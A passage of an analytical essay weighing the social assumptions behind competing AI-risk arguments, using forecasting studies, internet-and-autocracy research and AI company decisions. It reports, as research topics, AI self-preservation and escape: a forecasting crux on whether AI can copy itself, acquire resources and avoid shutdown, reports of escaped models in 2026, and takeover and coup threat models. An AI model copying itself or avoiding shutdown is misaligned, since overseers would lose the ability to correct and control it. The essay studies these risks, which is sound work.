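| Democracies gain a lead and don't abuse it | Different leaders | Great-actor |
| Chip controls buy enough time | Powerful AI arriving after China can make its own advanced chips | Trend-collision |
| Leading companies accept costs for safety | Different executives, or stronger competition | Great-actor, if executives really have a choice |

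The scientific premise does not depend on who runs Anthropic, since Amodei thinks other companies would build powerful AI almost as fast. The premise about chips depends on when powerful AI arrives, because he expects chip controls to hold China back for a few years at most. The controls would achieve much less if powerful AI took fifteen years.

### Earlier hopes for the internet

Amodei acknowledges that similar hopes have failed before, including the hope that trade would liberalise China. The internet is a particularly close comparison because people also expected it to carry information that dictators could not stop. In 1989 Ronald Reagan said that "the David of the microchip" would bring down totalitarianism. In 2000 President Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

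Early data seemed to support the view that the internet spreads democracy. Christopher Kedzie reported in a 1997 RAND study that email connections predicted a country's level of democracy better than income did. But free countries may simply have let people connect sooner. In *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* (2015), Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann found that the autocracies most determined to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet. They found no effect of the internet on movement towards democracy.

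The optimists were partly right about protest. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network that spread early in the home towns of its founder's fellow students. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), they estimate that 10% more VK users in a city meant about 19% more protesters there in December 2011. But VK also increased support for the government, and Vladimir Putin stayed in power. Of the countries in the Arab uprisings, only Tunisia became a democracy, and its president suspended parliament in 2021.

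Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya used surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries for *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021). They found that mobile internet reduced approval of governments, but only where it was uncensored. In Europe, populist parties gained votes as mobile internet spread. The internet therefore caused more trouble for elected governments than for autocracies that censored it.

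An experiment in Beijing bears directly on Amodei's hope for AI that no dictator can block. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) describes how Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students free tools for getting around censorship. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers temporarily rewarded students for reading such news, many kept reading after the rewards ended and became more critical of the government. An AI assistant might reach more people, because they could ask it a question without first looking for a foreign newspaper, but a government can also supply its own assistant.

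*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Amodei's claim that prosperity promotes democracy is also uncertain. *Income and Democracy* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, found that the link between the two disappears when researchers follow the same countries over time.

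The predictions about the internet failed mainly because governments could control the networks and many people did not look for political news. This supports Amodei's view that the effect of AI depends on who controls it, but gives much less support to his hope that free information would then gradually weaken autocracies.

### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI was structured to resist commercial pressure. A nonprofit's board controlled the company, owed no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The board reportedly asked Amodei, who had left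 OpenAI in 2020, to replace Altman and merge the two companies, but he declined. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The crisis is a weaker test of safety governance than it seems, because a law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused it, not concern about product safety. The board also barely explained itself, and a board with clear evidence of danger might have kept more of the staff on its side. But the crisis shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if employees and investors can take the business elsewhere. Two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives."

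Outside authorities had more success. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Restraint and retreat

Companies have both accepted costs for safety and abandoned promises that became expensive.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic keeps back a chatbot it had built before ChatGPT came out | Restraint |
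| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands a safety team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power | Retreat |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance | Retreat |
| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | Retreat |
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds stronger protections against biological weapons to its best model | Restraint |
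| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop training if its safeguards are not ready | Retreat |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses to lift two limits on the Pentagon's use of its models | Restraint |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Restraint |

Most of the acts of restraint had a limited cost. For example, the filters that block help with biological weapons make up close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Amodei's defence of the company, which says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Companies have good reason to publicise such decisions and none to publicise the shortcuts they take, so any such list probably makes them look better than they are.

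The retreats were mostly from promises that set no limit on what Anthropic might have to give up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* in February 2026 that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the race pressure that Mechanize and Aschenbrenner describe, and it affected Anthropic even though its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety.

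Amodei's position then changed. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that transparency laws and export controls were not enough. In his September essay he called for a slowdown, and Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine. The January essay had left room for such a change by allowing for much stronger measures if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

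A second part followed on November 30. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, until at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the delay was six weeks, that over 100 employees were moving to safety work, and that Amodei asked Congress for rules.

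This delay tests race pressure directly, unlike a withheld release. Six weeks is short, but the leading American companies were so close together in 2025 that a delay of that length could erase most of a lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. This is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution, although one day's share price is hard to interpret.

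### Staff who left in 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation was the best known of several. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote a letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

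These people had different complaints, and Hitzig's was not about catastrophic risk. Employees who think their company behaves well rarely publish letters about it, and those with concerns may keep quiet to protect their careers or shares. So resignations are a poor measure of how safe a company is.

They may still influence it. A French translation of Amodei's call for a slowdown appeared on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned. If Amodei was responding to the outcry, his call was a counter-reaction that another chief executive might also have felt forced to make. Resignations could also weaken a company's commitment to safety, since the people most willing to object will be absent when it makes its next decision.

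### How much people like Amodei matter

Amodei benefits if readers accept that someone will build powerful AI anyway and that responsible companies should lead. His proposal to deny chips to China would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. But he also argues for higher taxes on the rich, and he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He admits it is awkward for the head of an AI company to list AI companies as a danger.

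The case for taking such people seriously is that they know things outsiders don't. Amodei helped to document the scaling laws, which describe how AI improves with more computing power, and he sees models before the public does. He can also change what a leading company does, as the refusal to the Pentagon and the November delay show. But he is a specialist only in the technical half of his argument, not in politics, and even specialists don't always forecast better than generalists. In Tetlock's long-range study, they did better on nuclear proliferation but not on changes of borders.

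In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that safety staff at AI companies are tempted to overrate how far their own good intentions, or their chief executive's, will decide the outcome. He expects the fastest-growing companies to dominate in the long run, so safety work will survive if it helps growth but not if it slows growth. He adds that many insiders hold beliefs that market conditions have selected.

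It matters how quickly competition removes careful leaders. Suppose two companies start at equal size, and one triples every year while the other spends more on safety and grows 2.5 times. The careful company still has 41% of their combined size after two years, but only 14% after ten. If Amodei is right that powerful AI is a year or two away, competition may not have time to remove careful leaders. But fear of falling behind was enough to make Anthropic weaken its promise in February, even though it hadn't lost the market. Nielsen's argument therefore seems stronger for costly, open-ended promises than for a delay of a few weeks.

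In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. Amodei replied to critics in November that he has always wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. So far he has had mixed success. California and New York passed transparency laws that Anthropic supported, but he wrote in January that policymakers in Washington had largely rejected both chip controls and modest regulation.

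## Which assumptions bear the most weight

The seven arguments reach very different conclusions, and people who debate them often can't say which premise they disagree about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for those premises in hundreds of interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each one, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.

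The arguments for 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated over 90% of their facts and forecasts, but left about a third of their causal claims and over 40% of their value judgements unstated.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for premises that clashed. They call a clash a "root" if settling the pair's other disagreements would not remove it. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy clash at seven points. Four of these follow from a single disagreement about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

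| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

These speakers disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen, and much less about present facts or which outcomes would be good.

These figures come from one podcast, whose guests include many technologists. Two language models worked separately and a third made the final decision. For existential risk, the first two agreed on exactly where the arguments clashed only 59.9% of the time. Human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the comparisons between speakers. The models inferred unstated premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, so they may have supplied premises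 that some speakers would reject. The 40.1% figure does not measure only disagreement about society, because the causal claims include purely technical ones, such as whether an AI that rewrites itself can escape its safeguards.

Koçak and colleagues also list 32 causal mechanisms that pessimists used. Nine speakers said that safety and governance would fall behind AI's abilities, seven worried about concentrated power, and six worried about complacency. The list does not include a race that forces companies or countries to neglect safety, although most of the seven arguments depend on one. Perhaps guests took the race for granted, or perhaps the models merged it into broader mechanisms.

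### Two groups that stayed apart

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 22 participants in April and May 2023. Half were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and half were "concerned", mostly AI safety researchers. They spent eight weeks looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their definition covered extinction and a near-permanent collapse of civilisation, but not a coup or a loss of political influence.

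The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Researchers are often this stubborn too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars clearly reported that beliefs had shifted, and another 41% gave complicated answers.

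The best crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Most of that reduction would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if the tests found no such abilities. The sceptics would raise theirs tenfold if the tests did find them, but their median estimate of the chance of that was only 1%.

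The Forecasting Research Institute lists four main sources of the disagreement. Three are technical: when AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The fourth is how well society will respond to the danger, and the sceptics expected it to respond better.

Participants' reasons for changing their estimates suggest that this fourth source matters. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public after GPT-4 came out. One of the three, a specialist, went from 21% to 18% after thinking about regulation and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model." The specialist's original estimate of the risk of human extinction had therefore included a hidden assumption that regulation would make no difference.

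However, trust in society is hard to reduce to one policy. One question was whether governments would adopt a set of AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Every concerned participant would have worried less if they did. But learning the answer would widen the gap between a typical pair of sceptic and concerned participant by about 7% on average. This can happen if the sceptic thinks adoption is less likely than the concerned participant does. The sceptics may have expected society to cope in some other way.

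### Measuring an assumption's weight

An assumption's weight depends on how far the conclusion would move if the assumption failed, and on how unsure people are that it holds. Let *q* be the probability that it holds. Let *h* be the chance of the outcome if it holds, and *g* the chance if it fails. The overall estimate is then *qh* + (1 − *q*)*g*. Learning that the assumption holds moves the estimate by (1 − *q*)(*h* − *g*), and learning that it fails moves it the other way by *q*(*h* − *g*). Multiplying each movement by its probability and adding them gives an average movement of

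2*q*(1 − *q*) × |*h* − *g*|.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example that matches the best crux for a typical concerned participant. This person initially puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%. A reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening, and the estimate would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The assumption that it won't happen therefore has *q* = 0.8, and the estimate moves by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues instead use a logarithmic measure, by which learning whether the event happens provides only about 5% as much information as learning from an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen.

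An event that would change a forecast a lot can still carry little weight if it is unlikely. If AI systems killed people in two separate and increasingly deadly events by 2030, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave this a 0.2% chance, so the average movement is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. These "red flags", as Rosenberg and colleagues call them, are worth watching for, but waiting for them is unlikely to teach people much.

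Measuring in percentage points can also make a sceptic's cruxes look trivial. In a matching example, a sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. The average movement is only 0.9 points, although the estimate could more than triple. Weights are therefore easiest to compare within one person's estimate or within one argument.

### Six assumptions and seven arguments

Six social assumptions recur in the seven arguments:

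- **Lag:** adequate oversight arrives later than dangerous capability.
- **Weak reaction:** counter-reactions from publics, firms and governments are too weak to change the course of AI.
- **Competition:** anyone who holds back loses to someone who doesn't.
- **Leverage:** people keep their political voice only while the powerful need their work, taxes or military service.
- **Small group:** a few people can take and hold power without wide cooperation.
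- **Lock-in:** the outcome is very hard to reverse.

The table shows what happens to each argument if one assumption fails and the others hold. "Breaks" means the conclusion no longer follows. The ratings are judgements, and another reader could defend different ones.

| Argument and conclusion | Lag | Weak reaction | Competition | Leverage | Small group | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: extinction or permanent concentration of power is likely | Breaks | Weaker | Weaker | Same | Weaker | Weaker |
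| Mechanize and Aschenbrenner: nobody can hold back for long | Same | Weaker | Breaks | Same | Same | Weaker |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: extinction is the default | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Same | Same | Same |
| Slow loss of influence: people permanently lose control of institutions | Weaker | Weaker | Breaks | Breaks | Weaker | Weaker |
| AI-enabled coups: a few people could take over a country | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Same | Breaks | Weaker |
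| *AI as Normal Technology*: people can stay in control without drastic measures | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Same | Stronger | Stronger |
| Amodei: democracies can steer AI towards a good outcome | Stronger | Mixed | Mixed | Stronger | Stronger | Mixed |

If oversight arrives in time, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to expect extinction by default, but they could still be right about what superintelligence would do if someone built it. Their argument doesn't depend on lock-in, because extinction is permanent whatever happens to political systems.

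Amodei's ratings are mixed because some of his reasons conflict. If companies could hold back despite competition, the leading ones could do more safety work, but a careful company would have less reason to build powerful AI before a careless one does. Strong public alarm could produce the laws he wants or delay the medical research he hopes for. If no outcome becomes permanent, democracies can correct their mistakes, but an early lead over China matters less.

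### The ranking

The assumption about competition ranks first. It affects all seven arguments, and two would fail without it. The evidence also leaves plenty of doubt about it, since nuclear weapons spread to far fewer states than forecasters expected, and in 2026 Anthropic both gave in to competitive pressure and held back despite it.

Lag ranks second. It might rank first by size of effect alone, because adequate oversight could prevent most of the disasters described in the seven arguments if it arrived in time. But the assumption is less doubtful for early dates. The successful responses to alarm described earlier took between 17 months and 13 years, so anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 should be fairly confident that oversight will be late. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s should be much less sure, so the assumption carries more weight for them.

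The strength of competition and counter-reactions also determines much of the lag in government responses, because governments respond slowly when they fear losing to rivals and when public pressure is weak. Giving all three assumptions full weight would therefore count some of the same uncertainty twice.

The assumption of a weak reaction ranks third. It affects every argument, but each could still hold if it were false, because a strong reaction can come too late, as in *AI 2027*, or go in the wrong direction, as after Sputnik. Alarm rose sooner in 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but it had not produced a ban by early December.

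Lock-in comes fourth because it mainly affects how bad an outcome would be, more than whether it happens. For example, a coup would be less harmful if citizens could reverse it within a year, but it would still have happened. This assumption is very uncertain. Countries became more democratic as their oil ran down, but AI income might never run down.

The assumption that a small group can act alone ranks fifth. If it is false, the argument about coups fails and four others are affected, but its weight depends heavily on the date. Armies in 2026 still needed human soldiers, so the assumption was probably false for most countries and there was little uncertainty about it. It will become more uncertain, and so carry more weight, as governments automate their security forces.

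Leverage ranks last because it matters to only two arguments. It would rank near the top for anyone who worries mainly about a slow loss of influence. The evidence from oil states also leaves real doubt about whether the assumption holds. The ranking counts all seven arguments equally, so anyone who finds one much more convincing than the rest would do better to rank the assumptions using that argument's row of the table.

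### Premises that opponents share

Mechanize's founders look forward to full automation, while Kulveit and colleagues fear it could leave people powerless. They disagree about whether people will be better off afterwards, but both expect competition to push firms and states towards full automation. If competition turns out to be weaker than they think, the optimists and the pessimists will both be wrong. Aschenbrenner also expects competition to have this effect, as Amodei did in January 2026.

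Narayanan shares a less obvious premise with Kulveit and colleagues, that people keep their influence partly because organisations can't work without them. They disagree about whether AI will remove the need for people, which is mostly a question about technology and how organisations use it. Evidence that people can keep political influence without being needed would be good news on either view, because it would then matter less whether AI removes that need.

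Forethought and Amodei both think a few people could use a robot army without anyone else's cooperation. Forethought uses this to argue for limits on everyone, including democratic governments and AI companies. Amodei also wants limits, but he wants democracies to arm themselves with AI first. The more confident he is in the shared premise, the more his plan depends on having those limits in place before the weapons.

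Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures, but both positions depend on governments acting competently before a disaster. A country that is slow to pass laws on accident reporting would probably also be slow to ratify a treaty on superintelligence.

Methods for finding disagreement can easily miss shared premises like these. Koçak and colleagues counted points where two speakers' claims clashed, and the Forecasting Research Institute searched for questions that would bring opponents closer. A premise that both sides accept produces no clash, and testing it might not bring them closer, even when both arguments depend heavily on it.

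### The premise that AI is different

A common objection is that one larger premise, that AI is different from anything before it, matters more than all six assumptions. If a sceptic says that people have controlled dangerous technologies before, a worried person can reply that none of those could outthink people. If someone imagines a system intelligent enough to get around any obstacle, every base rate seems irrelevant. According to the objection, this explains why people who know the same facts give estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds, and why arguing about legislatures and coups will never bring those estimates closer.

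The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics and the concerned participants in its project started from different views of the world. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that typical ratings of expected harm were similar but that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks such as misaligned AI and concentrated power, which have no historical base rates.

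In the institute's project, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Agreeing that AI will become very capable therefore doesn't settle how dangerous it will be, or how soon.

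The premise is also too vague to compare directly with the six assumptions. AI might be different because it improves faster than laws can change, which would support the assumption about lag, or because it can replace soldiers, which would support the one about small groups. Each claim has its own evidence, and one can be true while the other is false.

An example shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if AI is not fundamentally different, however society responds. If it is different, the chance is 40% with a poor response and 5% with a good one, and the two responses are equally likely. The last two columns show how far the overall estimate would move on average if someone learned either whether AI is fundamentally different or whether society will respond well.

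| Confidence that AI is different | Movement from learning whether it is | Movement from learning how society responds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 11.2 points | 8.8 points |
| 90% | 4.0 points | 15.8 points |

The objection holds for the person in the first row, who has more to learn from evidence about AI itself than from evidence about politics, but not for the person in the last row, for whom society's response carries almost four times as much weight. People already convinced that AI is different have a stronger reason than sceptics to study how governments and companies behave, although they often treat that as a side issue.

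Concerned participants in the institute's project said they would worry slightly less if evaluators had found no dangerous abilities by 2030, and sceptics said they would worry much more if evaluators had found them. The participants therefore let evidence count against the premise, though its defenders could still dismiss any such evidence by saying that today's models are too weak. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of escaped models in the summer of 2026 are relevant to whether models have dangerous abilities, but an escape alone doesn't show that a model can also acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

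## How the assumptions could be tested

Evidence from the next few years could count against most of the six assumptions. The table gives one such observation for each.

| Assumption | Observation that would count against it | Data needed | Answer before 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Binding rules usually take effect before models reach danger levels set in advance | Dated test results and dated laws | Probably, for the abilities tested |
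| Weak reaction | Companies or governments change course for at least a year after public alarm, and more so where alarm is greater | Repeated polls, laws and training plans, by country and company | Yes, for reactions to current AI |
| Competition | A leading company stops training stronger models for six months, its rivals continue, and it is still among the leaders a year later | Training dates, test scores, revenue and staff departures | Only if a company stops |
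| Leverage | Governments that need people's work and taxes less still respond to voters as before | Tax records, staffing of armies and offices, and how closely policy follows opinion | Only by analogy, as with oil states |
| Small group | People with advanced AI try to seize power and fail because staff, suppliers or the AI refuse | Records of attempts, and realistic exercises | Partly, through exercises |
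| Lock-in | People reverse an arrangement that looked permanent | Decades of history after the arrangement begins | No |

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is a first, very small test of the assumption about competition. The assumption about leverage is harder to test directly, because no government has yet replaced most of its taxpayers and soldiers, and once one has, the result would come too late to warn its citizens. Researchers could test the small-group assumption by giving officers, data-centre staff and AI models an unlawful order in an exercise and counting the refusals. Refusing is much easier in an exercise, so the count would probably overstate how many would refuse in a real coup.

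Lock-in cannot be tested early enough for a warning to be useful. Suppose a locked-in regime has a 2% chance of falling each year and an ordinary one has a 10% chance. An observer who initially thinks the two equally likely, and then sees a regime survive for three years, should be only 56% confident that it is locked in. After 20 years, when a warning would be too late, the observer should be 85% confident.

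### Dated forecasts about institutions

One method is to ask people for dated predictions about laws, companies and voters, then score them against simple benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects such forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and is due to run for three years. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, and its authors include Philip Tetlock and Arvind Narayanan.

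The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The table shows median forecasts for the survey's social and policy questions.

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | Experts: 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
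| Two of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | Experts: about 25% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | Experts: $46 billion if AI progress is slow, $70 billion if rapid |

The experts' answers on whether a government will restrict a release imply a roughly constant chance of 14–18% a year, so the experts don't seem to expect governments to become much quicker to act as AI becomes more capable. A forecast of "nothing changes" would give 0% for each date. If no government has restricted a release by 2028, that forecast will be more accurate than the experts' for the first date, but a single question is weak evidence of which approach better predicts what governments do.

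The same question also shows how much depends on wording. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and that a US government order dated June 12 suspended foreign nationals' access to it and another model, Mythos 5. The order came two days after the survey closed. It did not count because Fable 5 was already public, though a historian would probably call it the kind of event the experts were asked about.

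The panel has had trouble with wording before. An early question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" while being almost certain that most would not. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

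The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time its panel survey repeated a question, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeated questions can show whether people change their minds as evidence arrives. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth survey, which asked about benefits. If AI progress is rapid, the forecasts include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. These outcomes matter a great deal, but we would learn little from them about how institutions respond to danger.

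A three-year panel can score only short-range forecasts. Questions from the 2022 existential-risk tournament may help test longer-range accuracy, because some resolve by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use those to study how short-run accuracy relates to longer-run accuracy.

Surveys without dated predictions are much less useful. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), almost all the foreign-policy experts agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. That shows how common the assumption about lag is, but not whether it is true.

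### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a new law within a year of a serious AI accident. If the accident doesn't happen, nobody scores the forecast.

Forecasting each step separately helps to distinguish assumptions that a single figure combines. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people forecasting in 1997 whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Both therefore put the overall chance at 18%. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so the first forecaster was badly wrong about the regime's survival and the second about the bomb, but nobody could have seen this difference from their overall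 forecasts.

The LEAP panel's reasons show a similar disagreement about AI. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that rapid progress would leave less time for policy to adapt. But some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population. A forecasting question on whether new rules will be adopted within a year of a fatal AI accident would test that belief directly.

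Most conditions of this kind will not be met in time. The experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, so roughly five out of six forecasts that depend on one would never be scored. Smaller incidents happen more often, but governments may respond to them differently.

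A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some of that gap may come from other things the experts associate with rapid progress, such as light regulation. Similarly, a government that tolerates risky AI may have more accidents and pass fewer laws after them, even if each accident makes a law more likely.

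### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes conditions in one place but not in another. The EU's AI Act may have created one, because new enforcement powers over AI models took effect in August 2026. Suppose companies used to release models in Europe two weeks later than in the United States, and the gap grew to six weeks after August. If nothing else had changed, the new powers would account for the extra four weeks.

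This comparison can miss the effect of rules that lead companies to change their behaviour everywhere. If a company adds safeguards to its models worldwide to satisfy the EU, the gap between Europe and the United States might stay the same even though the rules worked. Countries also choose their own rules, so those with strict rules may already have had more cautious companies or more worried voters.

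Changes of leadership at AI companies could test premises about the influence of particular people. But chief executives, unlike national leaders who die in office, usually leave for reasons connected with how the company is doing, and there are only a handful of leading AI companies. A larger sample of technology firms would include enough sudden deaths and illnesses of chief executives to study, though few of those firms would have faced a choice between safety and staying in a race.

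### Backtests on history

Researchers can also apply a theory to the past, using only what people knew at the time. But anyone who builds or tests the theory today already knows what happened. Language models have the same problem. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) reports signs that a model predicting election winners from candidates' biographies used information about the results.

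Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't reliably work, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026). *WorldReasoner* (2026) describes a system that gives a model a simulated date and hides all later evidence. This restricts what the model can look up but doesn't remove what it learned in training.

A more thorough solution is to train the model only on text from before a cut-off date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this with recent cut-off dates in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) went much further back in *Introducing talkie*, training a model on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how poorly it predicted the wording. Prediction error rose for events after the cut-off,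 especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This does not yet test forecasting, since the model may give a description a low probability because it contains an unfamiliar name or a word like "satellite", even if the event was predictable. A better test would compare the probabilities the model gives to a true outcome and a false one described in nearly the same words, such as a parliament passing or rejecting a bill. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* also objects that Levine and colleagues did not publish enough for others to reproduce their forecasting experiment.

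Talkie's conversational answers are more entertaining than informative. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports answers in which a second world war was unlikely and 2026 was a world of steamships and railroads, views that plenty of people in 1930 would have shared.

Keeping later text out of the training data is also difficult. Talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a Chinese model that was meant to use only text from before 1424. The model's author later found eighteenth-century editing in 19% of the documents.

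Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several such models on historical events from 1700 to 2025. By the looser of two standards, one version of their own model answered correctly for 20.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.6% of those after it. If its success rate is the same for leaked events as for those before the cut-off, its training text may cover about 3% of later events, though some correct answers could be lucky guesses. They traced two leaks to journals that began before 1913 but continued afterwards, which the library had catalogued by their starting year.

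The low figure for earlier events is a bigger problem, because a model with so little information about its own time will forecast badly whichever theory of politics is right. In *Chronologic* (2026), the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6 on questions of historical knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting from the past only as a future use. Their models are therefore not yet ready to test any of the six assumptions. Even a much better model would have information only about how societies responded to older technologies.

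### A test of whether governments respond too late

The assumption about lag is specific enough to test fully. Researchers would first choose ten dangerous abilities and set a warning level and a danger level for each. For example, a model might reach the warning level by copying itself to another computer in a simplified test, and the danger level by doing so on well-defended real systems.

| Part of the test | Definition |
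|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer, government body or independent evaluator publishes evidence that a model has reached the warning level |
| Response | A binding rule takes effect in the developer's home country and lets an authority stop the training, internal use or release of models with that ability |
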